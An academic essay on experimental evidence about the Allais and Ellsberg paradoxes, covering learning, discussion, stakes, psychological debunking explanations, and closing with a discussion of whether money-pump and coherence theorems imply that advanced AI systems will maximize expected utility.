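In *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) gave 52 people fifteen rounds of the common-ratio problem. Each round had two choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, with lower chances of winning in one choice than in the other. An expected utility maximizer takes the safer gamble in both choices or the riskier one in both. One group of 26 people saw how the gambles they chose turned out, and the other 26 saw no results. Five rounds therefore give 130 pairs of choices per group.

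| Pair of choices | Saw results, rounds 1–5 | Saw results, rounds 11–15 | No results, rounds 1–5 | No results, rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble both times | 44 | 63 | 27 | 25 |
| Safer gamble both times | 25 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Allais's pattern | 37 | 26 | 53 | 56 |
| The reverse pattern | 24 | 11 | 29 | 31 |

Among people who saw results, the number of pairs that violated expected utility fell from 61 at the start to 37 at the end. Among the others, it rose from 82 to 87. The groups already differed in the first round, when 12 people in one and 18 in the other violated the theory, so seeing results doesn't explain the whole gap at the end. But only the group that saw results changed much, and more than half of its drop in violations was in the reverse of Allais's pattern.

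Among those who saw no results, five people made Allais's choices in all of the last eleven rounds. They had plenty of time to reconsider and didn't, which is some evidence that they endorsed those choices. The evidence is weak because people can settle into a habit without having a reason for it, and one other person made the reverse choices in all eleven rounds.

The odds in these gambles were known, so seeing a result gave people no new information about them. Some economists think it still helps, because people have preferences that fit expected utility theory but need practice to find out what they are. This is called the discovered preference hypothesis. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015), in *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing*, take their results as support for it. When they repeated the same problems over several rounds, people violated independence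 and coalescing less often. Coalescing is the principle that two separate 5% chances of a prize are as good as a single 10% chance of it. But people also became less likely to answer the same question in different ways. Some of the early violations were therefore probably accidents, and fewer accidents would reduce violations even if nobody's preferences had changed.

Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, tested a version of the Allais problem with unknown odds. They had 63 students bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of 100 red, yellow and blue balls, without knowing how many were of each color. In one choice, students could take a sure sum or a bet that paid the same sum on red, nothing on yellow and a larger sum on blue. The other choice was identical except that red paid nothing either way. The sure-thing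 principle implies that a student who takes the sure sum in the first choice should take the safer bet in the second.

The students made fifteen such pairs of choices. Thirty-one of the 63 drew a ball after every choice and learned whether they would have won, while the other 32 saw no draws. Those who saw draws learned a good deal about the urn, in which 60% of the balls were blue. On average they guessed 54%, while the other group guessed 36%. Yet the students who saw draws violated the principle about as often in later rounds as in earlier ones. Among those who saw no draws, the rate of violations fell by about one percentage point per round.

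This is the opposite of what Van de Kuilen and Wakker found, but it is little evidence about Allais's own choices. In both groups, most violations reversed his pattern, with students giving up the sure sum in one choice and playing safe in the other. Students who saw draws also drew a ball between the two choices of a pair, so an expected utility maximizer could have switched because of new evidence. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that each new draw should have mattered less, which would have reduced the apparent violations over time. No such reduction occurred.

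Herweg and colleagues conclude from these and later studies, including a 2024 experiment by Breig and Feldman in which people could revise their decisions, that reconsidering choices tends to make them more consistent with expected utility. They seem right about the overall direction, but the experiments give conflicting evidence on whether results or repeated thought causes the change, and a fall in careless errors could account for much of it.

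### Learning what one wants and playing for the average

Most of the new consistency in Van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment came from people who took the riskier gamble both times. Four of the 26 people who saw results did so throughout the first five rounds, and nine did so throughout the last five. Only three took the safer gamble throughout the last five. In common-ratio problems the riskier gamble usually pays more on average. If it did here, these people may have been learning to maximize their average payoff rather than finding out how much they disliked risk. A cautious person can also satisfy expected utility theory by taking the safer gamble every time.

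Someone who makes thirty choices in a row may also start to think of them as a series. Samuelson's colleague refused one bet but would have taken a hundred, though he hadn't learned anything in between. Liu and Colman (2009), in *Ambiguity aversion in the long run*, describe several experiments on this effect. Keren and Wagenaar found in 1987 that people showed the certainty effect in gambles they would play once but not in repeated ones. In 1982 Montgomery and Adelbratt explained expected value to their participants and printed it beside each gamble. Participants who would play only once mostly chose against expected value, and some remarked that such calculations were irrelevant to a single play. When they would play many times, they chose the gamble with the highest expected value.

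Those participants understood the average and didn't want to follow it in a one-off choice. Buchak's theory predicts this behaviour from an agent whose attitude to risk never changes, so a fall in violations over many rounds doesn't show that people have given up that attitude. A better test would let people practise and then offer them one last choice, for a large prize, that they know won't be repeated. If they had discovered preferences that satisfy independence, they would obey the axiom there too.

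Experience can also mislead. In Allais's Gamble 2, only one ticket in 100 pays nothing, and a person who plays it fifteen times has an 86% chance of never drawing that ticket. If the gamble always pays, they may stop thinking about that ticket and come to like Gamble 2 without finding out whether they are willing to accept the risk of getting nothing. Harman and colleagues (2015) found that people learning about gambles from experience can give rare outcomes either too much or too little weight, depending partly on when those outcomes occurred and how large they were.

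### A hundred bets on the unknown urn

Liu and Colman tested whether repetition also reduces ambiguity aversion. They asked 69 students in Taiwan to imagine choosing between two urns, one with a known mixture of colours and one with an unknown mixture, and guessing the colour of a ball drawn from it. A correct guess paid 500 Taiwan dollars (about US$16.50) with the known urn and 600 (US$20) with the unknown one. For a single draw, 32% chose the unknown urn. When they had to choose one kind of urn for 100 draws, with a computer resetting the unknown mixture each time, 51% chose the unknown urn. Of the 47 students who chose the known urn for one draw, 18 switched to the unknown urn for 100, while five of the other 22 switched the other way.

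Another 69 students imagined running a company that could launch one of two service programmes. Advisers put one programme's chance of success at 50% and the other's at somewhere between 40% and 80%. For one country, 57% of the students picked the second programme, and 71% picked it when their choice would apply to ten foreign subsidiaries. All of these students answered the one-country question first, but the effect also appeared in a second experiment that varied the order.

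The students saw no results between the two questions, so the prospect of repetition alone changed their choices. If red and green are equally likely, the unknown urn pays 30,000 Taiwan dollars on average over 100 draws and the known urn pays 25,000. The unknown urn also has a 96% chance of paying more than 25,000. Yet about half of the students still preferred the known urn, which would have reduced their average winnings by a sixth. No real money was at stake, so they lost nothing by choosing it.

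Repetition is more reassuring when the urn is reset with a random mixture before each draw, because good and bad mixtures then tend to cancel out over many draws. If every draw came from one fixed urn and the player always bet on the same colour, a bad mixture would lower their odds on each of the 100 draws. Many real decisions resemble the fixed urn. For example, a company that misjudges a new technology may make the same mistake in every country where it uses the technology.

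### Discussion in pairs

Groups do well on problems whose answer one member can demonstrate to the others. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, report that in their 2007 and 2010 studies, people who could consult others violated dominance less often and made fewer errors about probability. The Allais problem is less clear-cut, and many of Moskowitz's subjects kept to Allais's choices after discussing it.

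In the 2012 study, 272 students in California bet on the colour of slips drawn from six envelopes. Each envelope held 36 slips, of which between 9 and 14 were red. The rest were green or blue in unknown numbers. For each envelope, students chose a colour and stood to win $10 if a slip of that colour was drawn. With 11 red slips there are 25 others, so at least 13 must be green or at least 13 must be blue. A person who treats green and blue alike therefore bets on one of them when there are fewer than 12 red slips, and on red when there are more than 12.

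By this standard, 164 students (60%) were ambiguity-neutral. Only 22 (8%) were ambiguity-averse, meaning they bet on red even when there were fewer than 12 red slips and kept betting on it as the number rose. Another 32 were ambiguity-seeking, and 54 made choices that fit none of these attitudes.

Charness and colleagues then put students in pairs, usually a neutral student with one who wasn't. The two could talk before each filled in the sheet again. In some sessions, students whose sheets matched in all six rows got a bonus of $1.25 if they won.

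| First attitude of the neutral student's partner | Partner became neutral (no bonus / bonus) | Neutral student took up partner's attitude (no bonus / bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 2 / 7 | 2 / 8 |
| Seeking | 11 / 11 | 5 / 4 |
| No coherent attitude | 10 / 18 | 6 / 12 |

Charness and colleagues expected ambiguity-neutral students to persuade all the others. When neutral students were paired with ambiguity-seeking ones, 22 changes were toward neutrality and 9 were away from it. With incoherent partners, the counts were 28 and 18. With ambiguity-averse partners, the changes were about even, with 9 in one direction and 10 in the other. Overall, the share of neutral students rose from 60% to about 67%. The paper also gives a figure of 75%, which can't be right because the shares for the separate versions were 65% and 69%.

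The bonus makes the conversations harder to interpret. It raised the share of pairs who agreed from 30.5% to 84%. Charness and colleagues calculated that $1.25 was too little to make anyone abandon a real preference, but they considered one envelope at a time, and the bonus depended on all six. Suppose a neutral student's partner makes the same choices except for betting on red when there are 11 red slips. Agreeing to that bet costs the neutral student about 7 cents on average and earns them about 44 cents in expected bonus, so they have a good reason to agree even if their partner hasn't convinced them.

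Changes in the sessions without a bonus are better evidence, but they were few, and some may have happened by chance. Students weren't very consistent even on their own. In a related experiment with 132 people, 36% either made incoherent choices or changed their apparent attitude between two similar rounds. Someone who looked ambiguity-seeking on the first sheet because of a careless answer would probably look neutral on the second, since neutrality was by far the most common attitude. This would explain some of the movement toward neutrality. Careless answers should also have made some averse students look neutral later, but averse students moved no more than their neutral partners did, so they may have argued their side well.

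If the better reasons persuaded people, and Raiffa was right about the urns, ambiguity-averse students should have changed their minds, as people do when someone shows them that they have chosen a dominated option. Charness and colleagues think most people don't work out the argument for neutrality by themselves, so many neutral students may never have made it. An averse student can simply say that they know how many red slips there are. A quick defence of ambiguity-seeking is harder to think of, and nobody can defend incoherent answers. The results fit the idea that people change their minds when they can't think of a defence for their choice. Discussion that works this way is reasonably good at catching careless mistakes, but it doesn't settle which of two positions is correct when people can defend both.

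Charness and colleagues also describe an experiment by Keck, Diecidue and Budescu, who asked people what sure amount of money each of 15 gambles was worth to them. Before discussion, 35% to 39% of their subjects valued gambles with vague odds less than similar ones with precise odds, and 25% to 31% valued them more. Keck and colleagues report that discussion moved people significantly toward neutrality, meaning that they valued both kinds equally. But afterward, 30% to 50% were still averse to vague odds, depending on the gamble, and only 25% to 35% were neutral.

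Compromise alone could produce a shift of this kind, without anyone arguing for neutrality. If an ambiguity-averse person and an ambiguity-seeking person meet halfway, both end up closer to the neutral value, and so to expected utility, because they started on opposite sides of it. A group of people who were all averse would have no such reason to move.

### How common ambiguity aversion is

Ellsberg's choices are often said to be typical, and experimenters commonly find that 60% to 70% of people prefer the known odds. Binmore and colleagues expected to find a lot of ambiguity aversion and wanted to know which theory explained it best. They used decks of red, black and white cards and changed the share of red cards to find where each subject was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and where the subject was indifferent between betting against red and betting against black.

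The sure-thing principle requires the two points to be the same. If the subject also treats black and white as equally likely, both points are at one third red. An ambiguity-averse subject will still bet on red when somewhat less than a third of the cards are red, and against red when somewhat more than a third are, so the first point is below one third and the second is above it.

Binmore and colleagues also tried to remove any suspicion of cheating. Before the real choices, subjects watched an experimenter count out the cards for a practice bet and put them in a shuffling machine, and a subject then turned up the winning card. Subjects in the Harvard laboratory left with $22 on average. The experimenters ran two more versions in London, one with 76 people, to see whether wording or a chance to hedge had hidden the effect.

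About a third of the answers fell in the small region around one third red, and no rival theory did as well. The gap between the two points averaged only about one percentage point. A statistical model of the London data also fit best with a slight tilt toward ambiguity aversion. In that model, subjects follow the sure-thing principle but stray from it 20% of the time when that means avoiding unknown odds and 10% of the time when it means seeking them. The last round looked like the earlier ones, although Binmore and colleagues had thought that people might change with practice.

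Binmore and colleagues' results differ from those of earlier studies in large part because they used a stricter test of ambiguity aversion. If they had looked only at bets on a single colour, between 53% and 73% of answers would have seemed strongly averse, depending on the version. But someone who thinks black is rarer than white will also prefer to bet on red, so experiments with only one choice can't distinguish ambiguity aversion from such a belief. The stricter test can miss people who really are averse, because they can fail it with one careless answer.

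Ambiguity aversion also depends on whether subjects can choose the colour they bet on. In their experiment with 132 people, Charness and colleagues fixed the colour offered as the alternative to red. About 24% of subjects were ambiguity-averse in each round, compared with 8% when subjects could pick the colour. Charness and colleagues suggest that many people suspect the experimenter of leaving out the colour on offer to save money. Expected utility theory allows caution for this reason. But picking the colour also lets people hedge, as Raiffa suggested, so the lower figure doesn't prove that suspicion alone explains the difference.

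The proportion of people who are ambiguity-neutral depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. Charness and colleagues report that only 15% to 20% of the subjects in a 2007 study by Halevy were ambiguity-neutral. In a study by Ahn and colleagues, where people divided a budget among securities with known and unknown chances of paying, 78.5% were ambiguity-neutral. Many people may therefore already choose between urns like expected utility maximizers before they reflect.

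Few subjects in Charness and colleagues' main experiment were ambiguity-averse, but most of those who were had a strong aversion. Of these 22, 16 bet on red even when only 9 of the 36 slips were red. They accepted a 25% chance of winning when a bet on green or blue, chosen by a coin toss, would have given them a 37.5% chance. MacCrimmon and Larsson found something similar in 1979. Of their 19 subjects, 15 were ambiguity-averse when the known chance of winning was one third, and six still were when it was one quarter.

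### Stakes, long shots and losses

Ellsberg defended caution about unknown odds only for high stakes, so most of these experiments are a poor test of his defence because their prizes were small. The prize was $10 in Charness and colleagues' study, and Liu and Colman's larger sums were imaginary. Ellsberg would expect a low rate of ambiguity aversion in such bets, and that low rate doesn't show that people would ignore unknown odds when choosing a medical treatment.

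But his defence doesn't cover people who pay a lot to avoid unknown odds when little is at stake. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, describe a 1964 experiment by Becker and Brownson with prizes of $1. Becker and Brownson kept only the ambiguity-averse subjects for the main experiment, about half of those they screened. To avoid an urn with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, these subjects gave up 72% of the bet's expected value on average, or about 36 cents out of 50. When the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls, they gave up 28%. They paid more when the range of possible odds was wider, as maxmin predicts.

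Ambiguity aversion also depends on how likely a win is. Binmore and colleagues note that it is stronger when the known chance of winning is moderate or high. According to Charness and colleagues, a 2010 review by Wakker found that ambiguity-seeking is more common for unlikely gains. If an urn held balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, someone with this attitude would rather bet on one of those colours than take a known 10% chance of winning. A maxmin agent would never do that, because the worst-case chance of drawing that colour can't be better than 10%.

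The evidence about losses is less settled. In 1992 Camerer and Weber described Ellsberg's pattern as common for losses too. Wakker's later review found more ambiguity-seeking than ambiguity aversion when people stand to lose, and Binmore and colleagues say that some studies support this. If the later finding is right, it is harder to defend ambiguity aversion as caution, because a cautious person should want known odds at least as much when they might lose $100 as when they might win it. But these findings are about groups, and some people may still be cautious in both cases.

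### Knowledge of the subject

People rarely bet on urns outside the laboratory. In a 1991 study that Charness and colleagues describe, Heath and Tversky found that people would rather bet on subjects they feel they know about, such as football or politics, than on chance events they consider equally likely. Nobody knows the exact odds of a football match, so these people chose unknown odds over known ones. People who feel competent don't seem to mind the uncertainty that bothers them when they bet on an urn.

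The preference also weakens when people don't compare the two kinds of bet. Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that when each person priced only one bet, the known and unknown bets were valued about equally. In four further experiments, published in 2001, Chow and Sarin found that the difference was smaller than in direct comparisons but did not disappear. If the difference appears mainly in comparisons, a person may pay more for known odds in one setting than in another without having learned anything relevant to the bet.

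Professional experience doesn't reliably remove ambiguity aversion. Camerer and Weber report that when MacCrimmon gave Ellsberg problems to 35 business executives in 1968, only 10% showed the usual pattern, although some of the bets were on natural events such as a change in a share price. Yet almost half of the executives were ambiguity-averse when choosing between investments in countries with and without a historical record. They may have reasonably suspected that a country without a record is a worse place to invest, rather than disliking unknown odds, and the experiment didn't control for that belief. Reading arguments for and against Ellsberg's choices didn't change the executives' answers.

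Trading doesn't necessarily make people act as if they were neutral toward ambiguity, either. Charness and colleagues describe an experimental market in which Bossaerts and colleagues let people buy and sell securities, some of which had unknown chances of paying. The most ambiguity-averse traders could see what others were willing to pay for the ambiguous securities, but still refused to hold them over a range of prices. Their refusal affected the final distribution of wealth.

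## Whether psychological explanations discredit these preferences

Some people keep to Allais's or Ellsberg's choices after hearing arguments, practising and talking with others, and defenders of those choices count this as evidence against the axioms. A critic can answer by explaining where the preferences come from. Philosophers call this kind of answer a debunking argument. It runs as follows:

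1. A certain psychological process causes people to have the preference.
2. That process would cause the preference whether or not anyone had a good reason for it.
3. So the fact that people have the preference is no evidence against the axiom it violates.

If a psychological process would produce a preference whether or not the preference was rational, the fact that people have it is no evidence that it is rational. The preference could still be rational, just as a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms could be right about someone's weight.

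### Noise

The certainty effect may partly come from random errors. Suppose someone satisfies expected utility theory and prefers a sure sum to a slightly risky larger one. Dividing both chances of winning by five, as in a common-ratio problem, also divides the difference in expected utility by five. If the person's errors stay the same size, they will reverse the preference more often. Under one standard model of random error, someone who takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first choice takes it only 57% of the time in the second. A group of such people would seem to show the certainty effect, though none of them has Allais preferences.

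*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this problem by asking 900 people for monetary valuations instead of choices. It finds no systematic preference in Allais's direction. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that the valuation method is itself biased, so the question is still open. Noise also poorly explains why a few of Van de Kuilen and Wakker's subjects repeated Allais's choices round after round.

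### Complexity

Many theories attribute the certainty effect to distorted probability weighting. People tend to price a 90% chance of $25 below its average payout of $22.50, and a 10% chance of $25 above its average payout of $2.50. If a 90% chance seems smaller than it is, people give extra weight to the increase from 90% to certainty.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the way people value lotteries has anything to do with risk. Subjects valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 that held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In a lottery, they would receive the contents of one random box. In a "mirror", they would receive the average of all the boxes, which for this set is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values that mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake, however much they dislike risk. The main group of 184 subjects departed from the average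 value in the same pattern for mirrors as for lotteries, and about 97% as strongly. Those who departed from it for one kind also tended to do so for the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that people use rough shortcuts for anything that is hard to value.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) objects that the experiment confused people. Three quarters of the subjects made an error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median subject priced mirrors correctly but still misvalued lotteries. The blog Data Colada adds that 21% of subjects valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Random answers would also look like probability weighting, because most of the sums on offer are between $2.50 and $22.50, the expected values of those two lotteries.

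In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the average valuation of mirrors among subjects who made no errors is still wrong in the usual direction. Both claims can be true if most careful subjects priced mirrors correctly and a minority made large mistakes. But then complexity doesn't explain why that majority misvalued lotteries.

None of these tasks was an Allais problem. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) gave 999 people common-ratio choices, such as one between $26 for certain and a 90% chance of $30, and another between a 20% chance of $26 and an 18% chance of $30. In riskless versions of these choices, every ticket paid the same amount, which subjects had to calculate from a formula. Subjects also filled in a table of each option's odds and prizes, so that the experimenters could check what they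 had understood. The figures below show the percentage-point drop in the share of safer choices when the experimenters scaled the chances down.

| | Real gambles | Riskless copies |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who filled in the tables after all their choices | 17 | 14 |
| Subjects who filled in each table before choosing | 15 | 6 |
| The same subjects, when they saw that the copy had no risk | – | 4 |
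| The same subjects, when they took the copy for a gamble | – | 23 |

The first row resembles Oprea's result. The similarity mostly disappears when subjects first consider what each ticket pays, and much of what remains comes from people who mistook the riskless copies for gambles. They may have applied their usual attitude to risk where there was none. With real gambles, the certainty effect was 15 points when subjects filled in the tables correctly and 8 points when they didn't. If misunderstanding caused the effect, it should have been weaker among those who understood.

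The tables did not catch about a quarter of the plain errors in the riskless copies, so they probably missed some mistakes about gambles too. The share of real choices that favored the safer option also fell only from about 74% to 59%, and random error could produce that fall. Bernheim and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whether it did.

Enke and Graeber proposed in 2023 that people who are unsure how to value a gamble give a middling answer, which would produce the same pattern as probability weighting. If so, the certainty effect should be strongest when people lack confidence in their choices. But Bernheim and colleagues found an effect of 19 points when subjects rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, and an effect in the opposite direction when they rated it lower. In a follow-up with 600 people, the most common reason for doubt about a gamble was that the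 option they had chosen was risky. A person can feel that kind of doubt without thinking that they chose badly.

The way experimenters ask the question may also matter. In the model of *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people seem to distort probabilities because it is hard to compare a gamble with a list of sure sums. The model predicts that the apparent distortion can reverse if experimenters instead ask what chance of winning a prize would be as good as a given sum. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko found in 2022 that the Allais pattern depends on the stakes and on how experimenters display the gambles. Allais can accept the dependence on stakes, since he thought prudent people had most reason to want security when a fortune was at risk. The dependence on display is harder for him to accept, but it is an equal problem for Savage, who obeyed his own axiom only after he had set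 out the gambles in the ticket table.

### Unknown odds and complicated bets

Ambiguity aversion weakens when people don't compare bets. Fox and Tversky attributed the aversion to "comparative ignorance", the feeling of knowing less about one bet than about another. This process seems to ignore reasons, since considering a second bet doesn't change the odds of the first. A defender could answer that comparison helps people notice a real drawback, as someone may notice that a room is dark only after coming from a bright one.

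Another explanation for ambiguity aversion is that people have trouble combining probabilities. Suppose a lottery picks a number from 0 to 100, an experimenter puts that many red balls into an urn of 100, and someone bets on drawing red. All the odds are known, and the overall chance of winning is 50%. Halevy found in 2007, as Chen recounts in a 2024 paper, that people who were indifferent to ambiguity could usually work out such compound lotteries, while ambiguity-averse people almost never treated them as equal to a simple 50% chance. In 2015, Abdellaoui and colleagues found a weaker connection between ambiguity aversion and how people treat compound lotteries.

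The connection doesn't show that ambiguity-averse people are miscalculating. Bradley's agent, who dislikes uncertainty about the chances, has the same reason to avoid an urn whose contents have already been chosen by lottery. To tell whether the aversion comes from a mistake or from this dislike, experimenters would have to teach people the calculation and see whether the aversion remained.

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, devised a bet in which unknown odds can only help. The player draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back, draws again, and wins $3 if the colours match. If a fraction x of the balls are red, the chance of winning is

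x² + (1 − x)² = ½ + 2(x − ½)².

In one experiment, 708 Americans valued a bet that wins if two balls drawn with replacement from an urn of red and blue balls are the same color. The chance of winning is 50% if the urn holds equal numbers of each color, and higher for any other mixture. Even so, 44.6% valued the bet more highly with an urn known to be evenly split than with one whose mixture was unknown, and the average values were $1.10 and $1.01 respectively. A larger share, 54.9%, valued a bet on a single draw from the known urn, which also wins only half the time, more highly than the two-draw bet on the unknown urn.

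Most subjects seemed to know that uneven urns are better. Of 179 people who also valued urns with 40 to 60, 60 to 100, and 95 to 100 red balls, 147 ranked them correctly, allowing for ties. But someone can see that 95 red balls are good for this bet without working out that an unknown mixture can't be worse than an even one. Jabarian and Lazarus also couldn't rule out that subjects imagined a newly filled urn for the second draw. Even then, the chance of winning would have been at least half.

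Complexity explains part of the result. On average, subjects valued a bet on one draw from the known urn at $1.18, about 8.5 cents more than a bet on two draws from it, though both bets have the same known chance of winning. Switching to the unknown urn lowered the value further by a similar amount.

None of the main defences of ambiguity aversion justifies this second fall. A maxmin agent values the bet on the unknown urn by its worst case, a 50% chance of winning, and so never prefers the known urn. Ellsberg's cautious person wants protection against overestimating their odds, but here no mixture in the urn is worse than an even one. Many people who avoid unknown odds must therefore have some other motive or have misunderstood the bet.

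### Suspicion of the experimenter

In daily life it is often wise to refuse a bet with someone who knows more than you do, just as a buyer should be wary of a used car whose faults only the seller knows. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, suggests that people apply this rule to Ellsberg's urn because the experimenter knows what it contains, even when the experimenter cannot exploit that knowledge.

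Chen removed the better-informed party by letting participants fill one another's urns. In Zurich, 418 people in 16 sessions each sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. They then said how much they valued bets on a coin toss and bets on which symbol most of the others had sent. Bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin in 14 of the sessions. These valuations didn't affect anyone's earnings, so Chen ran further sessions with a €4 prize and a random draw from the symbols the others had sent. Participants again favoured bets on the symbols.

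This reverses Ellsberg's usual result, but Chen's change gave people a new reason to choose the unknown odds. They could guess which symbol others would like, and they tended to bet on the one they thought more common. In one of the sessions with prizes, 60% had sent the same symbol, so betting on that symbol gave a better chance of winning than a coin toss. Chen accepts that people may have a slight aversion to ambiguity that is outweighed by their belief in better odds.

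Other attempts to remove suspicion have had conflicting results. Chen reports that Li, Turmunkh and Wakker found no ambiguity aversion in 2020 when fellow subjects filled the urn. In 2015, Oechssler and Roomets filled an urn by letting balls fall past nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing why, and most subjects still avoided it. Chen suspects that the instructions in the 2015 experiment drew too much attention to how unpredictable the urn was.

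### From a cause to a verdict

Even if one of these explanations is correct, it doesn't show that the preference is wrong, because every preference has some cause, including the reasonable ones. Wakker (2025) argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, a comment on Oprea's mirrors, that a preference about risk is still a preference about risk even if the same mechanism operates where there is no risk. Wakker does think the pattern is irrational, and notes that Kahneman and Tversky said in 1979 that it leads to "normatively unacceptable" consequences. But that objection is to the preferences' consequences, so it would apply whatever had caused them.

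People can also find good reasons for something they first did out of habit. A child may save money only because her parents insist, and later decide that saving is wise. Someone might at first distrust the unknown urn as they would a used-car seller, and later accept Ellsberg's argument for caution when there is little evidence. A critic would then have to answer that argument, not just explain how the caution began.

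The intuitions behind independence have causes too. People comparing two options side by side often ignore what the options share, because this makes the comparison easier. Savage's table encourages this by lining up the tickets that pay the same. Savage's defenders will say that this shortcut responds to a reason, since a shared outcome can't matter. Followers of Allais deny that, so neither side can establish the second premise of a debunking argument without first settling the dispute over independence.

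The two-ball bet and Oprea's mirrors avoid this difficulty because both sides already agree on the right answer. The Allais problem has no agreed answer to check against, so the better test is whether the preference disappears when people understand its cause or when an experimenter removes that cause. The experimenter must do so without changing the person's reasons, which is why Chen's experiment is hard to interpret. By this test, the case against the certainty effect is weak, because the effect was stronger among people who understood the gambles in Bernheim and colleagues' experiment. Understanding doesn't reliably remove ambiguity aversion either. Chen cites a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 80% of subjects still showed it after learning about Ellsberg's paradox.

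### Mistaken choosers and careful defenders

One person might choose Gambles 1 and 4 because the percentages confuse them, while a philosopher might choose the same gambles after working through Buchak's theory and concluding that it is permissible to give extra weight to the worst outcome. An experiment that explains the first person's choice is not evidence against the philosopher's argument.

If most people who make Allais's choices are confused, a philosopher who defends those choices loses some support, because their popularity is then no evidence that they are reasonable. Popular choices may also not fit the philosopher's theory. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues 2026) reports patterns across many versions of the two Allais problems that no leading alternative to expected utility explains.

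A critic may also suspect that the philosopher was drawn to certainty first and found the theory afterwards. We can check this in cases where the theory and the attraction to certainty lead to different choices. A defender of maxmin should be indifferent between the urns if the unknown one can only improve the odds, and a follower of Buchak should price a riskless mirror at exactly what it pays. If they choose otherwise, their stated reasons probably don't explain their choices.

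## Whether intelligent agents would be driven to expected utility

Some writers on artificial intelligence use money pumps to predict how advanced systems will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If an agent violates the axioms of expected utility theory, some series of trades will make it give up something for no gain.
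2. Advanced AI systems will be too competent to lose things in this way.
3. So advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.

This is a claim of forced convergence.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with a version of the Allais problem. Someone prefers a sure $1 million (A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (B), but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether they get to play. If it lands tails, a switch determines whether they get A or B. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. After the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back.

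Only a naive agent can be exploited this way. A sophisticated agent declines to pay the first penny, and a resolute agent pays it but then leaves the switch at B. A system competent enough to satisfy the second premise can presumably predict its own choices, so the argument must rely on the stronger money pumps, in which a sophisticated agent pays to restrict its own later choices.

Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments, not proofs, and adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But a powerful machine might look coherent to people who can't spot its mistakes. For a real proof, he points to Wald's complete class theorem.

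### What the theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem proves the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both connect axioms to a utility function, and neither involves exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they rest on debatable assumptions about how agents plan.

Wald's theorem comes closest to showing that agents would be driven to expected utility. Under certain conditions, a policy that no other policy dominates must maximize expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. But Thornley points out that the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. It also assumes that the agent averages utilities when the odds are known, because it compares policies by their expected utility in each state. Someone with Allais preferences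 rejects that assumption, so the theorem can't be used against them.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent doesn't prefer a Fabergé egg to a lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose the dollar.

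But the agent doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that had given up the egg and a dollar would then refuse the egg alone. If it knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference.

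Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference either way won't object if someone swaps its goods in whatever direction completes a money pump. That doesn't answer Thornley, since the agent can follow the policy and object. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the theorems assume completeness but thought it harmless to leave the assumption out of an informal summary. The omission matters here because completeness is one of the axioms that advanced AI is supposed to end up satisfying. Another critic pointed out that an agent following the policy gradually fills in its missing preferences as it makes choices. The critic thought that in a world full of chance events, the agent would have to fill them in beforehand or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley answered that chance can leave any agent, even one with complete preferences, worse off than another choice would have.

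Thornley's policy doesn't protect agents with Allais preferences from money pumps. It works because the agent has no ranking to override, whereas Buchak's agent and the maxmin agent can rank all their options. To avoid the stronger pumps, they need resolve, which means sticking to a plan even when they come to prefer another option. Thornley rejects this defence in a reply to *On The Independence Axiom*, for Gustafsson's reasons.

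### Whether an advanced system would avoid every pump

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) cites a 2023 critique by the philosopher Adam Bales, who rejects both premises and doubts that the conclusion would be useful even if it were true.

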